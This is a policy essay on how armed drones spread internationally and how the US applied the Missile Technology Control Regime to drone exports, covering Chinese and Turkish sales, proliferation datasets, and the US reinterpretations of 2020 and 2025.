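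Nigeria is an example of a buyer with little money. E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* draws on interviews with Nigerian officers and analysts about the war against Boko Haram, an Islamist insurgency in the north-east. The United States had been reluctant to supply armed drones, and one general thought this was because Washington saw Nigerian terrorism as a local problem. Chinese drones were available, affordable and free of the scrutiny that came with American ones. Nigeria might well have chosen them even if Washington had been willing to sell.

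China also offered to build drones in its customers' countries. In 2017 it agreed to build a factory for CH-4 armed drones in Saudi Arabia, with plans for up to 300 aircraft, according to Defense News' *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales* (2018). The MTCR's ban on exporting factories did not apply as long as China classed the CH-4 in Category II.

Not all the buyers were happy. The UAE found its Chinese Wing Loong II drones disappointing and had to fly them alongside its unarmed Predator XPs, whose sensors AIN calls "vastly superior". Jordan bought six CH-4s, reportedly complained of heavy maintenance and limited capacity, and sold them in 2019 to the forces of Khalifa Haftar in eastern Libya. It then asked about American drones again, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Modernizing UAV Export Policy for Effective Coalition Forces* (2020).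 Iraq's government was more positive, claiming by February 2018 that nearly 100 per cent of its more than 200 strikes on Islamic State with Chinese drones had succeeded.

### Staying under 500 kg

Most of these exports complied with the letter of the MTCR, at least according to their sellers. A RAND study summarised in ADBR's *Market challengers in the burgeoning unmanned space* found that every medium-altitude, long-endurance drone exported by China and Israel had a payload below 500 kg. RAND called these drones "near-Category I". Most could perform many of the same missions as Category I drones at a significantly lower price.

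Makers gave up little by staying under the payload limit. The limit reflects the weight of a crude nuclear warhead, but a Hellfire missile, the Predator's usual weapon, weighs only about 50 kg. One Israeli drone can carry 450 kg, enough for good sensors or several missiles. A larger drone can stay up longer, carry better sensors and keep some weapons in reserve, but a government hunting insurgents who have no air defences does not need much of that.

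It is doubtful that all these drones belonged in Category II. The RAND study gave their range as less than 300 km, but this was the line-of-sight range, the distance over which a ground station can control a drone by direct radio link. The MTCR defines range as how far the aircraft can fly, regardless of limits on communications, and these drones can fly far more than 300 km. Some might also be able to carry a 500 kg payload by carrying less fuel, the kind of trade-off at issue over the M-11.

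Nobody outside the exporting government could determine whether a drone exceeded the limit set by the Missile Technology Control Regime. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018), sellers outside the regime were often not open about what their drones could do, or claimed capabilities just below the limit.

### Turkey and Iran

Turkey had been an MTCR partner since 1997, so unlike Israel and China it had a vote on the rules. It could export its best-known armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, without bending them, because the TB2 carries only about 150 kg and falls well short of Category I on any reading. Other partners therefore had little ground for complaint.

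The Turkish government first tried to buy armed drones from the United States, mainly to use against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). It failed, largely because of opposition in Congress, and supported domestic companies instead. By 2018 Turkish forces were using Turkish-made armed drones against the PKK in the south-east of the country, and the air force had received a second domestic model, the Anka-S.

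Turkey's drone exports grew rapidly after its TB2s saw combat in Libya, in Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used them against Armenian forces in 2020, and in Ukraine, which began buying them in 2019. *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports* (Tank, Funaiole and colleagues, 2025) attributes Turkey's success to fast delivery, low prices, a record in combat and lax conditions on use. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, shows that Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier of military drones by 2021, and that all six countries that acquired military drones for the first time in 2022 bought the TB2.

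The TB2 depended on foreign parts, including a Canadian camera turret that gave Canada some power over the drone. The crew uses the turret, made by Wescam in Ontario, to find a target and mark it with a laser for the missile. In October 2020, Canada suspended exports of the turret to Turkey after reports that Azerbaijan was using it in Nagorno-Karabakh. In April 2021, Canada cancelled the export permits after concluding that this use broke the assurances Turkey had given.

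By then the Turkish company Aselsan had spent some years developing its own targeting camera, and Baykar, the maker of the TB2, tested it on the drone in November 2020, about a month after the suspension. Canada had real leverage over the TB2 as long as Turkey had no substitute for the turret. The suspension came when a substitute was nearly ready, and it gave Baykar a strong reason to complete the switch.

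Iran was neither a partner in the MTCR nor an adherent to it. The main international limits on its arms exports came from the UN Security Council, which could do little to enforce them. Iran had been building drones since its war with Iraq in the 1980s, and by the early 2020s it was a leading supplier of loitering munitions. The CNAS dataset records transfers of its Ababil and Shahed drones to Russia, Tajikistan, Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. These drones carry small warheads, so most would have fallen in Category II even if Iran had joined.

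### What the datasets count

Researchers have measured the spread of drones in different ways, and their totals can seem to conflict. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built what they describe as the first systematic dataset of drone acquisition by country. They found that countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and that technological capacity strongly predicted whether a country would obtain the most sophisticated ones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drone programmes.

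They then worked with Schwartz to study which countries pursued or obtained armed drones, and only armed drones, between 1994 and 2019. From 1994 to 2010, a country's political system made no significant difference to whether it did either. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to do both. The three attribute the change to China's entry into the market, which made armed drones much easier to get for non-democracies than for democracies.

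According to the Majalla essay, only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011, and another 18 countries obtained them from 2011 to 2019. Eleven of those 18 bought from China, and nine of the 11 were not democracies in the year they first acquired armed drones.

The CNAS dataset is much broader, covering military drones of every size, armed or not, and counting leases, gifts and onward transfers as well as sales. It records 633 transfers between 1995 and September 2023, about 40 per cent of them to Europe. Africa received 84, 51 of them after the start of 2020. CNAS also singles out sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States since 2018.

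Sanders and colleagues used SIPRI's records to count the aircraft and munitions delivered, and Madhavan used them to list China's orders for armed drones.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majalla | Countries obtaining armed drones for the first time | 2011–2019 | 18, of which 11 bought from China |
| CNAS | Transfers of any military drone | 1995–September 2023 | 633 |
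| CNAS | Armed drone sales by Turkey, China and the US | Since 2018 | 69 sales to 40 countries: Turkey 65%, China 26%, US 8% |
| Sanders and colleagues | Armed drones delivered | 2001–2010 and 2011–2020 | 30, then 368 |
| Sanders and colleagues | Share of deliveries by production cost, including unarmed drones and loitering munitions | 2011–2020 | China 43%, US 28%, Israel 22% |
| Madhavan | Chinese armed drones ordered | Up to 2024 | About 415, from 17 countries |

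Much of the disagreement comes from what each source counts. One sale can cover two drones or fifty. A country that buys from China and later from Turkey is one new owner but counts as a customer twice, once for each supplier. In the CNAS data, China's sales peaked in 2014, whereas Sanders and colleagues, whose series ends in 2021, found that most of the spread in capability came in the last few years of that series, when China delivered large numbers of the Wing Loong II.

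The American share depends even more on the measure. The United States has made very few of the armed drone sales since 2018. But it supplied more than a quarter of the market from 2011 to 2020 if unarmed drones are included and the share is measured by production cost, because the Global Hawk is so expensive. In 2019, more countries operated at least one American drone (49) than operated an Israeli one (39) or a Chinese one (32). The United States had lost the market for armed drones outside its alliances but was still a major supplier of drones overall.

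Researchers also disagree about what counts as having an armed drone. The Stimson Center included drones that could be armed, and so named five buyers of American drones. RAND counted three countries with armed versions: Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. CNAS (2018) counted three countries with approval to buy armed drones, but listed France instead of Spain. The Majalla essay counted only France for 2011 to 2019, because Britain had armed drones before 2011 and the others had apparently not armed theirs.

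### Did American restraint create its competitors?

Critics of the American policy have made two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the refusals left customers for other suppliers. The Mitchell Institute's *Reforming RPA Export Policy* (2022), for example, argues that the refusals "created a vacuum in the global market" for China and others to exploit. The second is that the refusals created the competing suppliers. CNAS comes close to this claim when it writes that American adherence to the MTCR "has given rise to competition from China and Turkey".

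Some of the people making these arguments had an interest in the outcome. Linden Blue, the chief executive of General Atomics, said in 2017 that the policy was enabling competitors to "build a customer base for at least 20 years". The UAE paid for CNAS (2017), a report that recommended treating drones more like ordinary aircraft. *In Victory for Lobbyists, Trump Administration Loosens Drone Export Rules* (Summers, 2020) found that the Emirati ambassador had seen a draft and thought it would "help push the debate in the right direction". CNAS denied that the UAE had any influence over the report. These interests are a reason to check the claims against what each supplier did, though they don't make the claims wrong.

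Neither Israel nor Iran fits the second claim. Israel pioneered drones during the Cold War and led the export market before Washington had refused anyone an armed Predator. Iran was too hostile to the United States to get American drones under any export rules, and it had started building its own before the MTCR existed.

China would almost certainly have built armed drones as well. Its armed forces wanted them, state-owned aerospace companies had the engineers, and the government later prioritized unmanned systems in its industrial plans. Madhavan notes that Chinese firms began by adapting commercial technology and imitating proven foreign designs. The Predator's success probably did more to get them started than the American refusal to sell it.

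The refusals, then, mattered to China mainly because they sent it customers. By Madhavan's figures, the four Arab governments that Washington had turned down (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Egypt and Jordan) account for 183 of the roughly 415 armed drones ordered from China, or 44 per cent. Pakistan accounts for another quarter, but it buys most of its weapons from China anyway.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE import few Chinese weapons apart from drones and missiles, the kinds of weapon that the MTCR restricts, and Western companies still win most of the UAE's contracts. If price or a preference for China had been the main attraction, both countries would probably have bought a wider range of Chinese arms. The UAE's later order for American drones and Jordan's renewed interest in them also suggest that China was their second choice.

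The study by Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann supports part of this argument. It shows that armed drones spread differently once China started selling them, which is strong evidence that limited supply had been holding buyers back. It does not show that American restraint caused China to start selling, and it cannot fully rule out that demand was changing at the same time. Non-democracies became more likely to pursue armed drones as well as to obtain them, and several, including Iraq, Egypt and Nigeria, were fighting serious insurgencies in those years.

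Turkey is the best case for the claim that refusals create competitors. It was a NATO ally that wanted American drones, could not buy them, and came to sell more armed drones than any other country. But Turkey also had industrial ambitions and might have built drones anyway. France, Italy and Spain could buy American drones and still joined Germany in a project to develop a European one. French senators worried about depending on American infrastructure and support. Refusal probably made Turkey's programme more urgent and better funded, but the TB2 succeeded as an export because of its price and its performance in war. Western suppliers also helped by selling Turkey parts while the United States withheld the complete aircraft.

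The UAE shows the most direct link between a refusal and a new producer. It started its own armed drone programme after Congress blocked the Predator sale in 2002. The programme achieved less than Turkey's. In 2018 Woodhams described its main model as still in testing, although the UAE had by then become a modest exporter.

Congress, rather than the MTCR, was largely why Turkey could not buy American drones and why the United States first refused the UAE, so a looser reading of the regime would not necessarily have kept either country as a customer. American restraint strengthened competing suppliers, but the MTCR was responsible for only some of that restraint.

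American export limits seem to have slowed the spread of armed drones significantly in the first decade, although CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concludes that they did not significantly slow the spread of drones. Only three countries had armed drones before 2011, even though other governments were already asking for them. The UAE tried to buy Predators in 2002 and had to wait more than ten years for an armed drone of any make. During that time the United States and Israel were almost the only countries able to supply one, and both mostly declined, so the limits slowed the spread for as long as that lasted. Once China was selling armed drones, an American refusal could still deny a buyer the best sensors and the largest aircraft, but it could no longer stop the buyer from getting an armed drone.

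By refusing to sell drones, Washington also lost its say in how the buyer used the ones it bought elsewhere. France needed American permission before it could deploy armed Reapers, and the United States can cut off spare parts and ammunition to a customer that breaks the conditions of a sale. Washington had no such leverage when Jordan sold its Chinese drones to one side in Libya's civil war.

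## 2015 to 2021: from proposed amendment to reinterpretation

The Obama administration tried to influence how other countries used armed drones before its successor tried to sell more of them. In February 2015 it announced an export policy specifically for drones, replacing ad hoc review of each sale. The State Department's *U.S. Export Policy for Military Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) required buyers to promise to follow international law, to use armed drones only where they had a lawful basis for force, and not to use drones for unlawful surveillance or violence against their own people. Officials could also require that the government handle the sale of a sensitive model and monitor the drones after delivery.

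The strong presumption of denial for Category I drones stayed in place. Some news stories still described the policy as an opening to friendly countries, but analysts quoted in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Sets 'Stringent' Drone Sales Policy* (2015) doubted this. Joel Johnson of the Teal Group, a firm that follows the defence industry, thought exporters had gained a defined process but certainly not unrestricted sales. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center asked what would happen to a buyer that broke its promises. The published policy did not specify a penalty.

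These conditions applied only to American drones, and a government that disliked them could buy from China. The administration therefore asked other countries to make similar commitments. In October 2016 the United States and 44 other governments issued a joint declaration on armed drones, and the number of endorsing states later reached 53, according to Amnesty International (2023). The State Department's *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use of Armed or Strike-Enabled UAVs* (2016) affirms that international law applies to armed drones, that exporters should consider a buyer's record, and that governments should voluntarily report their exports "where appropriate". It has no control list, threshold or presumption against any sale, so a government could endorse it without refusing any buyer. It also states that its principles should not undermine a country's legitimate interest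 in making, exporting or acquiring drones.

Even so, China, Israel, France and the UAE stayed out of the declaration (Jensen 2016, *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade*). Turkey was not among the first 45 signatories either. Erik Lin-Greenberg, then at Columbia University, expected the declaration to have little effect on the spread of armed drones and thought it might backfire. Talks on more detailed standards were due to start in early 2017. In July 2020, American officials still described them as under way, and in 2023 Amnesty International was still recommending what the standards should contain.

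### The proposed speed limit

The Trump administration tried to change the MTCR rule itself. In October 2017, American officials gave the other partners a white paper proposing to move drones slower than 650 km/h from Category I to Category II, according to Defense News' *Here's how the Trump administration could make it easier to sell military drones*. A State Department official confirmed that the proposal was based on speed but would not confirm the figure, because partners keep their deliberations confidential.

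The United States had tried something similar before. In *Remarks for CNS-ACA MTCR 30th Year Event*, Van Diepen (2018) recalled that more than ten years earlier the partners had rejected an American proposal to take certain drones out of Category I. Van Diepen, who had long led American work on the regime, thought they had been right.

The Americans favored speed as a criterion because range and payload did not distinguish a large surveillance drone from a cruise missile. The Reaper cruises at about 370 km/h and the Global Hawk at about 575 km/h, both well below the speed of a typical cruise missile. The limit also suited American manufacturers. Bell and a Sikorsky-Boeing team were developing helicopters that could exceed 463 km/h and might one day fly without pilots, and an industry source told Defense News that leaving room for such aircraft was a key request.

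In March 2018 the United States made a formal proposal, now with a limit of 800 km/h. It included a definition of "cruise missile" and a method for measuring a drone's speed. The MTCR's technical annex had no such method, and apparently no such definition. A drone's speed would be the highest at which it could safely operate, a measure taken from existing airworthiness standards, so a manufacturer could not qualify simply by advertising a slow cruising speed.

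In April 2018 the administration also replaced the 2015 export policy, which it could do without anyone else's approval. The first of the five aims listed in the U.S. government fact sheet was to increase trade opportunities for American companies. Companies could now sell armed drones directly to foreign governments unless officials had a reason to route a particular sale through the Pentagon. The 2015 principles on lawful use remained, and buyers still needed American permission to arm an unarmed drone.

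Negotiations with the MTCR partners continued through five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries. The United States lowered its proposed limit to 700 km/h, to leave a wider gap below the speed of known cruise missiles, and excluded drones designed to be stealthy. It put a revised proposal to the October 2019 plenary in Auckland, but the partners did not reach consensus.

### The case for loosening the rule

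Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, was the main public advocate of the change. In *The Case for Reforming the Missile Technology Control Regime*, Ford (2019) accepted that governments should keep refusing to export missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, but he objected that many drones now exceeded the 1987 thresholds and yet posed little threat of that kind. *Drones aren't missiles, so don't regulate them like they are* (2017), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, traced this mismatch to the 1980s, when it made sense to group drones with missiles because most were either targets flown on one-way missions or very short-range surveillance craft.

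According to Ford, the presumption of denial largely shut MTCR partners out of a growing market and left it to suppliers outside the regime. Those suppliers, he argued, were less careful about proliferation, so large drones were spreading anyway, with weaker safeguards. He concluded that letting partners compete would probably help non-proliferation on balance, and warned that a regime that could not adapt might break.

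*U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* (Kimball, 2020) reported that companies had been lobbying for looser rules for nearly a decade, as sales to the American armed forces and intelligence agencies levelled off and foreign interest grew. One of their arguments, made in Defense One's *The White House Is Relaxing Drone Exports. Here's a Good Next Step* (2018), was that lost exports meant less money for research. Another was that American policy was inconsistent, since the UAE could buy advanced American fighter jets but only unarmed American drones.

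Ford's account of the market is only partly convincing. Most of the Chinese, Israeli and Turkish drones that customers were buying had payloads below 500 kg, and the presumption of denial did not stop any partner from competing for those sales, as Turkey had shown. Stohl similarly said in 2020 that the world market was moving towards smaller drones, to which the Category I rules do not apply. The rule handicapped the United States more than it did its competitors, because the Reaper was above the limit and American companies had less to offer below it.

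His argument about non-proliferation depends on whether American sales would replace Chinese ones or add to them. If a buyer chose an American Reaper instead of a Chinese drone, Washington would gain some say over how the buyer used it. If the buyer added Reapers to the Chinese drones it already had, it would have more drones, some of them larger.

### A precedent for missiles

Van Diepen gave his speech in February 2018, a month before the formal proposal. He accepted that circumstances had changed since the partners rejected the earlier proposal, but he called the need for a change "debatable" and offered no solution. He worried about what accepting the argument for drones would commit partners to on missiles.

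Supporters of the change said that large drones now did the work of piloted aircraft and had little to do with weapons of mass destruction. Van Diepen replied that this was becoming true of missiles too. China had built many ballistic missiles above the Category I thresholds and armed them with conventional warheads for tasks that other armed forces usually assign to aircraft. It was deploying large cruise missiles for the same purpose. Iran seemed to be doing the same, and he expected North Korea to follow soon.

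Other countries, including American allies with no interest in nuclear weapons, could then start to want such missiles, which would give producers an export market. Those producers could argue, as others already had for drones, that their missiles were ordinary military equipment, that the 1987 thresholds were out of date and that someone else would make the sale. Van Diepen therefore thought that any relaxation for drones would have implications, and might set a precedent, for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles.

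Ford's answer was the speed limit, which would keep cruise missiles and other fast systems under the old presumption. This narrows the change but does not address Van Diepen's point, because most of Ford's reasons for the change have nothing to do with speed. By 2025 others were making the argument Van Diepen had predicted. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* observes that missiles as well as drones have become "weapons of choice" and recommends that the United States supply more of both to its partners.

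### Why the partners did not agree

Any of the 35 partners could block an amendment. In December 2017 Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had studied the spread of armed drones, told Defense News that Russia might do so for geopolitical reasons. He added that the United States could then apply the speed limit on its own because the MTCR is voluntary, as it did two and a half years later.

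Ford thanked the partners that had supported the proposal and blamed "foot-dragging by some" for its failure. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports Under the MTCR*, Ford (2020) accused at least one participant of opposing whatever the United States proposed. He did not name it, though Russia fits the description.

This account comes from the losing side of a confidential negotiation, and obstruction probably wasn't the only reason the proposal failed. The United States would have had little reason to lower the limit by 100 km/h and exclude stealthy drones if its only opponent would have refused any proposal. Some partners presumably had real concerns about how close the limit was to the speed of cruise missiles. The State Department shared these concerns to some extent. One of its officials had said in 2017 that the wording needed care so as not to "inadvertently drop something else out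 like a cruise missile".

Van Diepen thought that consensus, however frustrating, made governments consider changes thoroughly and reduced the risk of unintended consequences. He listed major changes that it had not prevented, such as the extension to chemical and biological weapons and the compulsory catch-all controls, but all of them made the rules stricter. Both American attempts to relax the rules for drones failed. The regime was formed to restrict exports, so its 35 member governments will probably agree more readily to add a restriction than to remove one.

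The Congressional Research Service reports that all the MTCR meetings planned for 2020 were cancelled, and that BIS later told Congress the United States had acted alone because it saw no venue for progress in the foreseeable future. But the administration had been losing patience well before then, and Ford had warned in February 2019 that it would not wait indefinitely.

### The reinterpretation of July 2020

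On 24 July 2020 the White House announced that the president would "invoke our national discretion" to treat Category I drones that could not fly faster than 800 km/h as Category II. The MTCR guidelines and control list did not change.

The legal argument was that the guidelines allow rare exceptions and leave each decision to the exporting government. Ford (2020), in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, reasoned that a presumption that could not be rebutted would be a prohibition. He compared it to the presumption of innocence, which prosecutors can overcome with evidence. The United States then determined in advance that the presumption was overcome for every Category I drone below the speed limit. Officials would review applications for these drones case by case, with no presumption either way.

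The comparison with criminal law is imperfect, because a prosecutor has to overcome the presumption of innocence separately for each defendant, while the US government overcame the presumption of denial for a whole class of aircraft before any buyer had applied. It did so based on a feature of the aircraft, without considering who would buy them. A rule that allows exports only on "rare occasions" seems to restrict little if a government can make a permanent exception. But nobody has the authority to decide whether a partner has read the guidelines correctly, so the administration did not need anyone else to accept its argument.

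Ford also complained that most observers and participants seemed to treat the presumption as a ban. The United States had not, since it had already made exceptions for close allies. From 2020, it could sell to less favoured buyers without making an exception.

Acting alone also let the United States take back its concessions, so its policy was looser than the compromise the other partners had failed to accept. The national policy used the original 800 km/h threshold. Ford justified this by saying that the policy did not apply to cruise missiles and so needed no extra gap below their speed. The published rule also has no exclusion for stealthy drones.

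Ford promised that Washington would continue to notify partners before Category I transfers, refuse to export drone factories, and deny any sale that it judged to be intended for weapons of mass destruction. His paper mentions that American officials also applied a presumption of denial to exports to the Chinese company Huawei, including chips made with American design tools. By the same reasoning, an administration that wanted to sell chips to a restricted buyer could announce that the presumption had been overcome and leave the rule in place.

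The table shows how the policy treats aircraft that exceed both Category I thresholds. The figures for named aircraft are from Defense News, and the other entries are based on Ford's descriptions.

| Aircraft | Speed | Review after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Cruises at about 370 km/h | Case by case |
| Global Hawk | Cruises at about 575 km/h | Case by case |
| Airships and unmanned helicopters | Below 800 km/h | Case by case |
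| X-47B and Phantom Ray, experimental jet-powered combat drones | Cruise at near-supersonic speed | Strong presumption of denial |
| Cruise missiles | Above 800 km/h for known types | Strong presumption of denial |
| Hypersonic vehicles | Far above 800 km/h | Strong presumption of denial |

The speed limit allowed exports of the large drones that American companies most wanted to sell abroad, while still restricting the most advanced designs. It works less well as a measure of danger. Faster vehicles are generally better at delivering weapons, but the Congressional Research Service found that the effect of a speed limit on the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons was unclear. A slow drone can still spray a chemical or biological agent, and flying slowly can help it evade some air defence radars.

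The speed limit also had the weakness that Ford had found in the old thresholds. He had argued that fixed technical figures go out of date, but he replaced one with another. The United States stopped relying on it in September 2025, when it began to review exports of large drones the way it reviews exports of fighter jets.

Critics were more concerned about what other exporters would do. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, reported fears that other producers of drones and missiles would sidestep the guidelines too. An American official had told Reuters (2020) that the change could weaken compliance by countries such as Russia. The White House hoped that other partners would follow its example and adopt the same speed limit, but it could not stop them from using their national discretion for other purposes.

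### The Commerce Department's rule and the change of president

The State Department could apply the new policy to military drones at once. For drones on the Commerce Department's list, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to change its regulations, which it did on 12 January 2021, eight days before Joe Biden took office. Its *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) added a note under which drones in the new class "will not be subject to a policy of denial". Officials would instead check whether an export might support weapons of mass destruction, or military activities contrary to American security. The rule treated controlled parts and technology for such drones the same way, even if the drones were made abroad, so it also helped foreign manufacturers that used American components.

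In separate guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the drones kept their existing classification on the control list. Exporters still had to apply for a licence, and only officials' default answer had changed. BIS expected 20 more applications a year, because few commercial American drones were large enough to be affected.

The Biden administration kept the Trump administration's reinterpretation, a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in May 2022, and it continued to ask partners to amend the guidelines. It could have reversed the policy as easily as the Trump administration had introduced it, but administrations of both parties had now supported it.

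### Which sales followed

The first sale under the new policy was to Taiwan. In November 2020 the State Department approved the sale of four MQ-9Bs for about $600 million, which an official told Defense Daily would be the first use of national discretion since July. The Pentagon signed a contract for the first two drones in May 2023 and for the other two in March 2024, by which time delivery of the first pair had slipped from 2025 to 2026 and the second pair was due in 2027, according to Defense News (2024). Focus Taiwan gave the same delivery dates in March 2026. A few months later, Taiwan Security Monitor's *F-16s and MQ-9s Appear* put shipment between July and September but noted a report that drones had already arrived.

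The UAE has waited longer for its order of 18 drones, which the State Department approved the same month. The order was part of a $23 billion package that also included 50 F-35 fighter jets. Biden's administration held up the package, and the UAE suspended talks in December 2021 (Dawn, *UAE suspends talks with US on purchase of F-35 planes, drones*, 2021). David Alexander, the president of General Atomics' aircraft business, told Defense News (2023) that the Emiratis "couldn't wait forever" and had meanwhile bought from China, Turkey and others.

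In January 2024 Alexander told Breaking Defense that the company had separated the drones from the dispute over the F-35, which he called a big part of the delay. He expected a new formal request from the UAE within six months. In March 2025 the UAE was still waiting, according to ABC News' *US gives initial approval for Qatar to purchase MQ-9 armed drones*. That month the State Department approved a $1.96 billion sale of MQ-9Bs to Qatar, according to DSCA's *Major Arms Sales*. Almost five years after the reinterpretation, Qatar still had to sign a contract and wait for delivery.

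The reinterpretation was supposed to make it easier to sell drones to countries like these by removing the MTCR as a reason to refuse them. But the MTCR had nothing to do with the F-35 dispute or Taiwan's contracting delays. The State Department had also made clear at the announcement that other reviews would be just as demanding, with the "same rigorous review criteria" as before (Ortagus 2020, *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy*).

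The reinterpretation soon disappointed people who wanted more exports. Aviation Week called it *An MTCR Change Without Substance*. CSIS later described the change as minimal and partly blamed its implementation. The administration had let the State Department's non-proliferation offices write the detailed guidance, and the resulting process added its own delays and conditions. Senator Bob Menendez, who had called the decision "reckless", feared it would let governments that abused human rights acquire deadly weapons. Five years later, he had less to object to than he expected because sales had been slow, but the government could tell the officials delaying them to stop at any time.

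## Drone controls from 2022 to 2026

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both countries were MTCR partners and Russia held the regime's rotating chair, which it kept until October. Brockmann, Bromley and Héau interviewed delegates for *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (2022) and found that some coordination between Russia and the Western partners broke down completely in those months, while other work continued with less disruption. They thought the war had harmed the regime more than any earlier conflict between partners.

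Members had used the consensus rule in unrelated disputes before. Italy once blocked India's application because India had arrested two Italian servicemen, as Alberque and Wright note in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2021). India was still admitted in 2016, but Russia's dispute is with most of the other members.

In June 2026 SIPRI reported that Russia had been using its membership of three of the four main regimes, including the MTCR, to veto new entries on their control lists. The clearest failures were in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where proposals on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing did not pass. Some governments and the EU then adopted those controls on their own. The MTCR's list has barely changed. The partners had revised one item in the 82-page *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). No country has joined the regime since India, and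 an application that China made in the 2000s stalled over its record of missile exports.

The United States also lost interest in negotiating. According to SIPRI, the Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025 and cut back its contacts with foreign governments.

### Which drones countries were exporting

Russia bought its long-range attack drones from Iran, which had made no commitment to the MTCR. Russia is an MTCR partner, but the purchase broke no commitment because the guidelines restrict only exports. The UN arms embargo on Iran was suspended from 2023 to 2025, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook. The embargo might not have stopped the trade even if it had been in force, since North Korea sent Russia arms despite a UN ban.

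Dimitratos (2026), writing for the Greek defence site OnAlert, cites SIPRI data showing that the United States and Iran accounted for 86 per cent of the world's military drone exports from 2022 to 2025. About 95 per cent of the American drones went to Ukraine, and 99 per cent of the Iranian ones, mostly Shahed-136s, went to Russia.

| Exporter | Drones exported, 2022–2025 | Share of world total |
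|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,592 | 45% |
| Iran | 6,800 | 40% |
| Germany | 1,000 | 6% |
| Poland | 690 | 4% |
| Turkey | 381 | 2% |
| All other countries, including China | about 360 | 2% |

The shares are based on an assumed world total of 16,822. Dimitratos gives that number as the American and Iranian total, but the two countries' separate figures add up to 14,392, or 86 per cent of that. In 2025 Iran exported 2,002 drones and the United States exported 402, as American deliveries to Ukraine fell under President Trump.

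The count covers drones weighing at least 150 kg, loitering munitions and other one-way attack drones. It leaves out commercial models and the small first-person-view drones that both armies use in huge numbers. One-way weapons made up 97 per cent of the total, so countries exported only about 500 reusable drones in four years. Turkey probably supplied a large share of those, since it sold to 28 countries and the TB2 made up 58 per cent of its orders. This helps explain why Tank and colleagues, using CNAS data, ranked Turkey first and China second among drone exporters in 2025.

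Iran accounted for only 0.3 per cent of world exports of all major arms by volume in 2021–25, according to SIPRI's *Trends in international arms transfers, 2025* (2026), but its export volume was almost five times that of the previous five years.

The strong presumption of denial barely affected most of this trade, because one-way drones carry warheads far lighter than 500 kg. The large reusable drones covered by the 2025 US rule change were a small, expensive part of the market.

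### January 2025: more room for exceptions

On 3 January 2025, President Biden signed a memorandum on how the United States applies the MTCR. According to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the memorandum told agencies to be more flexible when they review certain Category I cases one by one.

The memorandum kept the strong presumption of denial but gave officials more discretion to overcome it for certain partners. It applied to every kind of Category I system, including missiles, but still ruled out help with factories. Tom Karako, who directs the Missile Defense Project at CSIS, thinks it arguably went further than either of the Trump administration's changes because it was not limited to drones. But he could not tell whether officials had put it into practice in any meaningful way.

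### September 2025: drones reviewed as aircraft

The second Trump administration took large drones out of missile review altogether. The State Department told congressional committees on 3 September 2025 that the change would speed up its decisions on sales and open new markets, and it announced the policy on 15 September.

The new policy changed less for the Reaper than the headlines suggested, because the Reaper is slower than 800 km/h and so had not faced the presumption of denial since July 2020. Officials had still reviewed it as a Category II item under the MTCR. They now apply the same general arms transfer policy as for a fighter jet. They weigh national security, regional stability, human rights, compliance with the laws of war and the risk that the weapon ends up with someone else, as The National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy*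 (2025) explains.

The change may matter more for faster drones. The 2020 policy left drones that could exceed 800 km/h under the presumption of denial, while the new policy has no announced speed limit. The Jerusalem Post names Kratos, Anduril and General Atomics among the companies that stand to gain.

The State Department did not change the list of controlled weapons or the scope of its regulations. It said that the MTCR "remains an important component of U.S. national security policy" and that it would still avoid contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It did not specify which drone models qualified, and the National Law Review found it unclear how the policy would apply to loitering munitions and other missile-like weapons.

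| | January 2025 memorandum | September 2025 decision |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | All Category I systems, including missiles | Drones only |
| Which buyers | Certain partners | Any, subject to review |
| Officials' default answer | Refusal, with more room for exceptions | None: they weigh each sale as they would a fighter jet |
| What stayed the same | The presumption of denial and the bar on factories | The control lists, the human rights and security review, and the rules on missiles |

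The first big test was Saudi Arabia's request for more than 100 MQ-9s, made in the spring of 2025. Reuters reported that the new policy would "unlock" the sale, which could form part of a $142 billion arms deal announced that May. But the policy did not approve the sale, which was still only a request in September 2025. "Unlock" also overstates the MTCR's role, because the presumption of denial had not been an obstacle since 2020, as with the UAE and Qatar.

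Reinterpreting the MTCR does not address Washington's other reasons for refusing drone exports, which can be strong. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that the United States had not sold or donated large drones to Ukraine because it feared that advanced technology would fall into enemy hands.

### Karako's case for going further

Karako called the September decision "welcome, overdue, and wholly insufficient". In his view, officials made the basic mistake in the early 1980s, when they began treating missiles like the nuclear weapons they might carry rather than like fighter aircraft.

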